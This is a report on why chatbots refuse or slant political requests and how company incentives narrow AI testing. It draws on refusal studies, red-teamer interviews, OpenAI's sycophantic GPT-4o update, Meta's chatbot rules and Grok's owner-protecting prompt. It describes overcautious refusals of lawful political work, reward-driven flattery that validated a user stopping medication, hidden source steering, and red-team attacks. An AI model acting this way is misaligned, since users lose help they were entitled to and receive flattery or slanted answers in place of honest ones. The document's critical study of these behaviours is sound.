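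A model generates an explanation for a refusal the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe what caused the refusal. Even an explanation that fits the pattern of refusals isn't good evidence of their cause. For example, Gemini 3 Pro refused most of the flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia and mentioned lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Google might have trained it to respect such laws. Or it might have learned from news reports that criticism of the Thai king often leads to arrests, and that association might have produced both the refusal and the legal explanation.

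A better test would be to add to the prompt that Thailand had repealed its law, for instance, and see whether the refusals stopped.

### State media in the training data

Suzor, a Board member who led the research, suggests in the commentary *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by developers could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. For example, developers might not check how much of their training text a government wrote.

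In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Some 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

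Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a data filter that blocked official websites would miss most of this text. Removing near-copies might work better. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report on this study and the Board's, includes a suggestion from machine learning specialist Carlos Carrasco-Farré that developers avoid treating thousands of copies of a state narrative as thousands of independent voices.

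Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training copies of Llama 2, a small open model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web text. All three made the model more favourable to the Chinese government when prompted in Chinese, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

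The training experiment is strong evidence that state media can change a model's answers, because the researchers varied only the added text. It doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models, whose developers use far more data and different methods. To study commercial models, the researchers compared their answers to the same questions in two languages. Nine people who didn't know which answer was which judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese version to be more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly there, models also tended to be more favourable to a government in its own language if the country had less press freedom. Language could affect the answers in other ways, but the training experiment makes it more credible that state media contributes to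 these differences.

According to Tang, the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. So the restrictions could have spread to the chatbots without anyone at the company or in the government intending it.

However, the study measured how favourable the answers were, not whether models refused, and its effects were weaker in English, the only language the Board used. Some of the Board's results also count against this explanation. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on whether to support a target in a restrictive jurisdiction, it answered no, usually mentioning human rights in its reasoning. State propaganda should have made its answers more favourable, so slanted text is a poor explanation for that model's refusals. It could explain more about DeepSeek-V3.2, which gave favourable answers to all 60 of the opinion questions about China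 that it answered.

### Caution about people's safety

Llama 4 Maverick also said there were no good reasons to protest against authorities in the same restrictive jurisdictions. Refusing to endorse a government while advising against protesting is what one would expect from a model trained to keep users out of danger. Across all the models, 57% of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive jurisdictions. The models' stated reasoning isn't a reliable account of why they gave these answers, but the pattern of answers also supports this explanation.

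Some caution is justified, because someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Bangkok could go to prison, and a model usually can't tell whether the person understands that. The Board worries instead about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. But its flyer request began with "There is a protest in" followed by the name of the jurisdiction, so a model could reasonably assume that people would use the flyer there. The models refused fewer of the limericks, which had no connection to a protest. A request for a flyer for a Brisbane protest would test the Board's example directly.

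Refusing is also a crude way to protect people, because it denies help to exiles and to dissidents who know the risk and accept it. A model could write the flyer and add a warning about the risk, so people could decide for themselves.

The test by Liu and colleagues shows how caution might differ from political restriction. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, some supporting the government and some opposing it. Half asked for help organising other people, such as running a petition campaign, and half asked only for help expressing an opinion. Each request came in three versions that differed only in whether the names of the cities and the government were Chinese, foreign or fictional. The table gives the share of requests that four American and four Chinese models explicitly refused in English.

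| Models | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |

Nearly all of the American models' refusals were of requests that were set in China and involved organising people. The published regression implies that, averaged over the three settings, they refused about 22% of requests to organise people against the government and 8% of requests to organise in its support. Concern for the user's safety would produce roughly this pattern, because opposing the Chinese government is more dangerous than supporting it. A developer's concern about its own legal exposure could produce the same refusals, and outputs alone can't show which concern caused them.

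The Chinese models, by contrast, refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government and 41.7% of requests that only criticised it. Liu and colleagues connect this with earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors concentrated on posts that could lead to collective action and often left criticism alone. Organising without permission can be risky in China whatever the cause, so the pattern could also partly reflect concern for users. But that concern hardly explains why the models refused 23.6% of requests that only expressed support for the government. Those refusals more likely come from a company wanting to avoid political subjects altogether.

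Liu and colleagues also asked three of the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. The models correctly classified 95.2% of the critical opinions as involving no mobilisation, so they weren't simply confusing opinions with mobilisation.

### Deliberate restriction in Chinese models

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in up to 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, while the five American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

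Pan and Xu argue that training data alone can't explain the difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models. They point out that switching the language from Chinese to English changed the refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, and that the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

The second argument is weaker than it looks because censors have also removed the most sensitive events from the Chinese web. A model trained on that text might lack information about them, and the study counts phrases such as "I do not have" and "I do not know" as refusals. Some of the refusals could therefore be accurate statements that the model lacks the information. Pan and Xu accept that their study can't establish that regulation caused the gap.

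The overall comparison between Chinese and American models also depends on which models researchers include. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusals was 18.4 points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity, but assigning the models to the two groups at random would produce a difference at least that big about 24% of the time. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the difference to −0.9 points. Their test with the changed place names is much better evidence because it compares each model with itself.

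*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine? (2025)* tries to distinguish censorship from safety by removing the political content from prompts and checking whether refusals fall. A fall shows that the political content contributed to the refusals, but a model that refused these prompts to protect users would also refuse less often once the dangerous subject was removed.

Researchers can sometimes tell which part of a system is restricting answers. The audit *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek's own service, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. This error probably comes from a separate filter rather than the model. However, when the Board ran DeepSeek's models on Google's cloud with the filters off, they still refused about a third of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions.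 At least some of the restriction must therefore be in the models themselves, so a foreign company that builds on them would get it too.

Counting only refusals can miss other restrictions. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, the difference in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was about 42 points smaller than in English. But 23% of the answers to political requests in Chinese were deflections, such as referrals to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as refusals removed only part of the difference between the two languages.

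### Rules that openly impose political requirements

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. As Pan and Xu describe the measures, Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. Providers must use lawful training data and prevent illegal outputs through screening and retraining. Article 17 also requires a state review before the launch of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

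China's cybersecurity standards committee published a standard in 2024 that sets numerical targets for these assessments. A model must refuse at least 95% of a bank of questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of a bank that it should answer. The second bank includes questions about China's political system and history. The state decides which questions belong in each bank, and the limit on refusals may encourage companies to train their models to give vague or official answers instead of refusing.

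Regulators enforce these rules. Pan and Xu quote the administration's own account of a 2025 campaign in which the company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and others improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. This account documents where the restrictions come from and how they reach the models. To measure their effect, researchers would need versions of the same model from before and after the changes. Among the Chinese models Pan and Xu tested, the one released before the measures took effect had the lowest refusal rate, 10%, but its academic origins could also explain that.

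The United States has no comparable licensing of political content. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order isn't politically neutral itself, because its main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. It binds agencies directly and companies only through their contracts, so a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it. But a company that uses one model for all its customers might change its filters for everyone to keep a federal contract.

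The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a broader policy in July 2026. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covers any company that markets AI systems. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency argues that customers expect accurate and objective answers, so a company may be deceiving them if it deliberately steers outputs towards some other goal without telling them. That includes steering to comply with a state law such as Colorado's, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. Errors caused by the technology's limits generally don't count as deception.

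The proposal calls for disclosure and doesn't prohibit any particular output. It also has little legal force, since a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). It could still influence filters, because a company might drop a safeguard against discriminatory answers for fear of having to defend it against claims of undisclosed steering. Noble and Tsukayama object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Calvert points out in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Board measured a real effect.

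The proposal might apply to some of the refusals that the Board found. One of the FTC's examples is changing outputs in response to political pressure, so a company that secretly trained its model not to criticise a foreign leader could be deceiving its customers. If the model had learned the same behaviour from its training text, the FTC's theory would probably not cover it, because the company wouldn't have steered the model intentionally.

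## Interviews with people who test and review AI systems

A model's outputs rarely show why its developer restricted one thing and allowed another, so some researchers have interviewed the people who test and review AI systems. Ren and colleagues spoke to 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it.

### Red teamers in China

The people Ren and colleagues interviewed were 26 years old on average, and only two were women. More than half had done red teaming for less than a year. Eight tested systems inside their own organisations, including three engineers who did this on top of another job. Two worked for outside contractors and five were university researchers. The others were a product manager and an outside expert on crisis management. Ren and colleagues found them through social networks and other participants, so the group may not be typical of Chinese red teamers.

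One participant described a day in which he read about new threats, designed a test with colleagues, ran simulated attacks, and then wrote a report with suggested fixes for other departments. In theory a separate "blue team", often the system's developers, defends against such attacks, but in several organisations the same people did both jobs.

The university researchers mostly chose which harms to look for from their own expertise or the literature. Clients, developers and managers had much more say in companies. One participant checked a bot that writes comments under social media posts. His team of four divided up a list of keywords, and their discussions never went beyond those words. The crisis expert, who tested a government chatbot, received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether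 the chatbot would use any of the terms.

A word list largely determines what a team can find. The team would miss a comment that insulted a minority without using a listed word. Few of the teams studied their users, and participants gave vague answers when interviewers asked whom they were protecting. One said teenagers, and another said only the customers of her company's shopping platform.

### Resistance, inertia and mediocracy

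Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational resistance" for a company's refusal to make the changes needed to address a red team's findings. Late testing is a large part of the problem. Eleven participants said that red teaming started after the software had been built, and four mentioned starting just before release, when a serious fault is expensive to fix.

One contractor's red team tested an AI weather forecasting system. The team first got it to produce fake disaster reports with entertaining touches, which the leaders thought might make good publicity. Then the team broke into the back end and paused the sensors linked to the AI. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to repair it. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. The team had already found the danger, so the order affected only what happened next. Ren and colleagues don't report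 whether anyone later fixed the flaw. Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the blue team, the defenders, should win.

"Organisational inertia" means that the red team finds little because of how the organisation has set up the team's work. Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to use that knowledge to decide where to look for faults, which led them to the areas that were already defended. One manager told a team to avoid attacks already documented online because the engineers would have fixed them. This saves time if the engineers have done so, but the team won't discover any documented attacks that still work.

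Outside experts can also narrow a test. Psychologists advised on a therapy chatbot, but their standard questionnaires often confused or annoyed users when an AI sent them. The developers had to shorten the questionnaires.

The researchers use the term "organisational mediocracy" for a company accepting that a harm exists but doing only enough to avoid trouble. A red teamer at an e-commerce company said that her company put shareholders first and aimed to be "the second least" compliant, because violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. This is one employee's description of a policy that other people presumably set.

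These episodes concern security, banned words and misleading content more than prejudice. Only two participants, aged 19 and 20, gave racial and religious bias as their field. They took part in the two pilot interviews, and the paper quotes neither of them. The study is good evidence that incentives can narrow testing, but it has almost no evidence on whether they narrow testing for bias against particular groups.

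### Who does the work

Red teamers often had less standing than the people whose work they tested. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern might not press a finding that would delay a senior engineer's product.

Ideas about gender influenced who did the most unpleasant work. The e-commerce red teamer said that when she joined, mostly men checked AI-generated pornography. One of the men told her the work was affecting his sex life, and a manager said it could harm the men's physical health. The work gradually passed to women, whom managers considered less likely to quit. Most companies offered no formal psychological support.

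Another participant explained that teams label such material partly to train automated labelling tools, so a change in who labels it could affect a filter, though it may not. Gender had no significant effect on safety ratings in the DICES-350 analysis described earlier, and Ren and colleagues didn't compare men's and women's labels. They suggest that female red teamers were more alert to unfairness, but two women are too few to support this.

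### Ethics staff before the chatbot boom

Similar complaints predate the red teaming of chatbots. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). All did some "responsible AI" work, such as checking products for unfairness. Eleven volunteered for it on top of their official jobs.

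The interviewees' companies mostly acted when outsiders pushed them. Some staff won support by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Several companies set up full-time teams only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed.

Staff also had to express their results in the company's usual measures, such as clicks, new users and lost customers. A harm that never happened doesn't show up in any of these. Several participants said managers listened to their concerns because of the participants' seniority, which suggests that managers might not have listened to a junior colleague with the same concern.

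For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mainly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often came to the ethics staff after training a model, when there was little time to change it. One interviewee said that nobody was hostile, but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

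The demand for numbers could decide an argument in advance. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that making a product slower or harder to use to prevent harm would cost less than leaving it unchanged. He never saw strong enough evidence, so the company kept putting engagement first. This resembles the reversed burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues described at NASA. The intern's account is more direct evidence about AI companies than they offered, although it comes from only one person.

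One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. Frequent reorganisations also broke up personal relationships, which ethics staff relied on because few of them could order a change.

Raising concerns could be risky. One man had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw no protection for whistleblowers. Interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised groups often felt most obliged to speak up, and so took more of the risk. If these colleagues burn out or lose their jobs, a review team may lose the people most likely to notice certain harms. An organisation's incentives could add to a social bias in this way, though the study doesn't follow any product closely enough to show it happening.

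Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers at large technology firms about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team at their company. A director told the researchers he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

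### Which pressures recur

*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on workshops held in mid-2022 with 33 content moderation experts, most of them Western, including academics and staff from Meta, Google and Twitter. They described companies that put growth above everything else and leaders who were reluctant to pay for safety. They also said cultural bias got into moderation when companies wanted one set of rules for the whole world, which led to vague policies written from a Western point of view.

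Blackwell had worked at Facebook and Twitter and recruited industry participants she already knew. They probably spoke more openly as a result, but she may also have heard more from people who shared her views.

The conflict between launching AI systems and checking them also occurs outside China. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in industry. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. In two, staff said that lack of time had reduced their bias tests to superficial checks. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) also describes red teaming in industry as competing for time within release cycles.

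The figure of 120 is a count of papers, not companies, and different researchers may have interviewed staff at the same few firms. People who agree to discuss obstacles in their work have probably faced some. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia, so the Chinese study fills a gap, but there are few others to compare it with.

Other pressures depend more on the country or firm. Frequent reorganisations were a major complaint in the study by Ali and colleagues but not in the Chinese one. Chinese testers worked from lists that the state had helped to write, while the Americans mostly talked about bad publicity and legal risk. Money matters as well. According to the review, start-ups find it harder than large companies to support this work. The e-commerce red teamer similarly thought that in China, Baidu could afford to spend more on security than companies trying to catch up.

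The studies also give different impressions of regulation. Many of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted legal standards, partly because engineers kept asking them whether the target for fairness was 80% or 85%. In the Chinese interviews, some teams tested for little beyond what the regulator had listed, which suggests a risk of setting such targets. Both impressions could be right, because a clear minimum would improve matters at a company that does nothing but could give a more careful company an excuse to do less.

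Tests can be narrow for reasons other than management pressure. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate red-teaming datasets. These interviewees also tended to overlook who was using the model and in what setting. The researchers trace this to how the dataset builders thought about risk, and found that people's academic disciplines influenced whether they treated red teaming as exploration or as classification. Even without deadlines, testers could still look only for the harms their training taught them to recognise.

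Ordinary staff can be an obstacle too. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an attempt to improve the checklists and audits at one technology organisation. After interviewing people and sitting in on meetings, the researchers concluded that the more pressing problem was that many staff didn't want to engage with such tools at all.

### The people who decide

Executives who set deadlines and approve launches hardly appear in this research. Deng and colleagues list them, along with lawyers and compliance officers, among the roles that need more study. They also call for more study of leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. One study in their review surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives, who reported trouble putting published guidelines into practice, but such a survey can't show what an executive knew or wanted before a particular launch.

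We therefore know managers' motives mainly from their subordinates. The leaders who stopped the attacks on the weather system may have wanted to protect the product. They may also have thought that the team had proved its point and that further attacks would only do damage. Interviewing the leaders and the blue team would have helped, though they would have had their own reasons to present the decision favourably.

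Secrecy also limits the research. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The published interviews may therefore understate or overstate the problems.

Interviews are still the best way to learn about some of the routes by which bias enters AI review. No audit of a finished product would reveal that a boss hinted to his red team that it should lose. If the contractor's account is true, an incentive reached the testing process at one company, but we can't tell from it how often this happens. In a survey cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% of the algorithm auditors who responded had made recommendations that weren't implemented, which gives a rough idea. But an auditor with one unimplemented recommendation out of fifty would count towards that 80%, and some of the recommendations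 may have been bad.

Interviews also cannot show that the released system was worse than it would otherwise have been. Researchers would need companies' records of what their red teams found and what the engineers fixed before launch, so that they could compare products tested early in development with similar ones tested at the end.

### Changing practice from within

Some staff do get companies to change. One participant in the study by Rakova and colleagues took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and shared them with influential colleagues. In a few companies, employees who campaigned for responsible AI made it a company-wide priority. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that had introduced compulsory impact assessments at the start of development, with a committee to approve sensitive uses.

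Red teamers in China had successes too. One found that ChatGPT could rewrite a piece of misinformation in many convincing versions, which gave his small team far more material for its attacks. The team adopted the method and began to lead the exercises, which the blue team had led before.

Deng and colleagues find signs of wider improvement since 2023, including more specialist jobs and more established tests for fairness. One study in their review interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and the interviewees thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously by the second round. Because the study returned to the same people, the change can't be explained by later interviews reaching better-informed staff, although the study still measures impressions. The gains are also fragile. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) notes that several companies closed or sharply cut their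 ethics and trust-and-safety teams during the layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that she rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offers to help them make a better product. This tactic is sensible when a fault annoys most customers, but it is likely to work less well when a filter wrongly blocks a small group of dialect speakers, because fixing the filter would barely change the product's average scores.

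## Company records of release, policy and staffing decisions

Company documents can show what the people in charge of a decision knew and what reasons they gave, whereas interviews mostly show how the decision looked to people who didn't make it. These documents become public when a company explains its own failure, journalists obtain internal papers, or a court makes a company hand them over. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is an unusually full account of a single release review.

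### How OpenAI launched a flattering model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth, as four former US government technology officials recount in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

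OpenAI's engineers often test many small changes to a model's training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate that for launch. The changes in this update concerned memory, fresher data and user feedback, among other things. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

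Testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose the main reward puts an honest answer 0.30 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.18, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new thumbs reward to see whether the flattery disappeared. Georgetown Law also quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The thumbs reward is a likely cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery it produced.

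The table lists the checks that OpenAI describes.

| Check | What it covered | Role in this launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
| Measures of hallucination and deception | False or misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress and didn't directly block launches |
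| Expert spot checks | How the model seemed to staff who knew its intended behaviour | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch checks specifically measured it. This gap between policy and practice existed even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were working on related problems.

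The A/B test was poorly suited to filling that gap because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward had trained the model on. A model that had learned to get approval by flattering people would do well on it. A classifier has the same advantage when it is tested on labels from the raters who labelled its training data.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results because a few testers vaguely sensed that something was wrong. The hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on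 Monday.

According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI went ahead with the update "despite recognized issues". That slightly overstates what OpenAI knew, since testers had noticed something odd but hadn't identified the problem. A company that withheld every update that seemed odd to someone would launch very few. But the testers' unease was a good reason to investigate further before launching, and public test sets for sycophancy already existed.

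The documented incentive is user approval, which OpenAI names both as a reward in training and as its reason for launching the update. The commercial incentive is inferred. Writers at Georgetown Law point out that AI companies want to make products people enjoy, and they list earlier events at OpenAI, such as the closure of a safety team in May 2024 and a reported cut in testing time in April 2025. These events may have contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't connect them to this update. The staff who approved it may simply have thought that users' ratings were the best available evidence of helpfulness. Either motive would have led to the same decision, so the launch doesn't show which one mattered.

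### Whether OpenAI's changes held

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

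Three months later, researchers at Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for them to be independently verified. They still didn't know who had authorised the April update or what results a model needed to launch. In August 2025 OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 did include results from sycophancy tests, which had been missing in April.

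A published score doesn't show whether a bad score would stop a launch. Better evidence would be a case in which OpenAI withheld an update because its testers objected, even though users liked it. The company would have little reason to publicise such a case, so the lack of a public example doesn't show that it broke its promise.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Even a thorough test can't correct a rule that permits the wrong thing. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots, according to Global News' version of the report, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Raters who followed the document would approve whatever it allowed, regardless of their own beliefs.

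Meta's standards allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, with some limits on sexual content. They also banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. One example of an acceptable answer was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

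Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. He said Meta hadn't revised the other passages Reuters had raised, and the company didn't comment on the example about race.

In that example, prejudiced content entered a company's rules openly, without any prejudice from the raters. The reason is unknown, but the writers may have wanted the chatbot to produce arguments on request without endorsing them, much as a platform lets users post opinions it doesn't share. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that a platform allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it itself.

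New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 and obtained emails and messages from early 2024, when Meta released the chatbots. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes these court documents, which reveal more about the rules on romance. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic companions that represented minors, and its global safety head agreed. According to a summary of a February meeting, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted Meta to emphasise "choice and non-censorship" and to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that staff were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

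Some of the documents support Zuckerberg. In one message, an employee wrote that Zuckerberg thought the chatbots shouldn't have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults shouldn't have romances with underage characters. He agreed with the safety staff on the second point. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the state cited. They record what other people understood him to want, and an employee could have misunderstood him or used his name to win an argument.

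The March messages make it harder to believe that the passages about children were only a drafting mistake, because staff were planning romantic chatbots for minors more than a year before Reuters asked about the rules. But none of the messages Reuters quotes shows who wrote the passages or whether Zuckerberg saw them.

The documented motive for the chatbot rules is a preference for fewer restrictions, and none of the messages Reuters quotes gives engagement as the reason. Critics may reasonably suspect that Meta also wanted teenagers to spend more time with the chatbots, since there is evidence of a similar incentive elsewhere in the company. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes a June 2023 Meta presentation on how the company ranks content, which said that ranking for teenagers was "especially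 driven by engagement terms".

Judge Bryan Biedscheid noted that Meta had argued at length that teenagers get round its age checks and other safety tools, yet in defending its chatbots it expressed "exasperated surprise" that people didn't use them as intended. He found misuse foreseeable and ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with under-18s in New Mexico.

Meta owes $942 million after a two-phase trial and plans to appeal, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Most of the case concerned social media, so the sum is weak evidence about harm from chatbots.

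Safety staff objected in early 2024. Meta removed the passages after the press asked about them in August 2025, and suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026, shortly before the trial. Responsible AI staff similarly told Rakova and colleagues that their companies mostly acted when outsiders pushed them.

### An instruction that favoured Grok's owner

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour through its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or President Donald Trump spread misinformation.

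Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, responded on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk wasn't involved.

The instruction named the two people it protected, which makes it unusually clear how the bias entered Grok. The instruction's effect would also be easy to measure by asking Grok the same questions with and without it and comparing Grok's sources.

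The motive is less certain. A natural inference is that somebody wanted to protect xAI's owner and his political ally. Babuschkin's explanation doesn't rule this out, since an employee can guess what an owner would like without being told. But the employee may also have thought that such sources were unfair or made the answers worse. If Babuschkin was right that nobody else approved the change, one person could alter which evidence Grok used on a political question, which was a serious weakness in xAI's review process whatever the motive.

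Users could catch the instruction because xAI didn't try to keep Grok's system prompt secret. At a company that hides its prompts, a similar instruction could stay in place much longer.

### Automating Meta's risk assessments

Before Meta launches a new feature, it assesses whether the feature could violate privacy, harm minors or spread harmful content. People used to do almost all of this work. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, citing internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

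Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies that it has met those requirements. A person reviews some projects, for example when they involve new risks or the team asks for feedback, but human review is no longer the default. Under the old process, a feature couldn't reach users until the risk assessors approved it.

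Meta disputed NPR's report. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said the system applies rules that people wrote in advance and sends flagged issues and anything the rules don't cover to a person. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions. However, the areas Sherman listed for the first stage included AI governance, youth protection and safety, which overlap with the sensitive areas NPR found in the documents.

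The two sides disagree more about what to call the procedure than about how it works. If people write a rule and software applies it, Sherman can fairly say that people made the decision. This works well for routine matters such as a schedule for deleting data, but less well for dangers nobody anticipated, because the system can send a project to a person only if the product team's answers to the questionnaire show something unusual.

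Meta also says it audits the automated decisions, but the protection this gives depends on the size of the audit. Suppose 900 projects get an instant decision and the system misses a serious risk in 18 of them. An auditor who checks 45 of the 900 at random would find about one of the 18 on average, and would have roughly a 40% chance of finding none. The auditor could use a sample of that size to estimate how often the system fails, but would miss most of the 18 projects.

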